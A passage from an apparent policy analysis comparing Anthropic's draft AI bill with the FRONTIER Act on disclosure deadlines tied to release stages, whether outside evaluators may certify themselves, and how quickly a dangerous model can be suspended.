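A duty tied to a late stage may also never apply, because the developer may not reach that stage. To prevent this, the rule could require publication at the open release or 90 days after the first outside use that isn't exempt evaluation, whichever comes first. In the invented release, publication would be due on day 60. If the developer stopped at the partner stage, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, publication would be due by day 130, with any details that could help attackers removed.

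The plan relies heavily on the outside reviewers, so it matters who they are. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft bill, while the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The bills also differ on what happens if a dangerous model gets past every check. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users. A system that starts with light checks needs the quicker power more, because more of its mistakes will be discovered after people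 have begun using the model.
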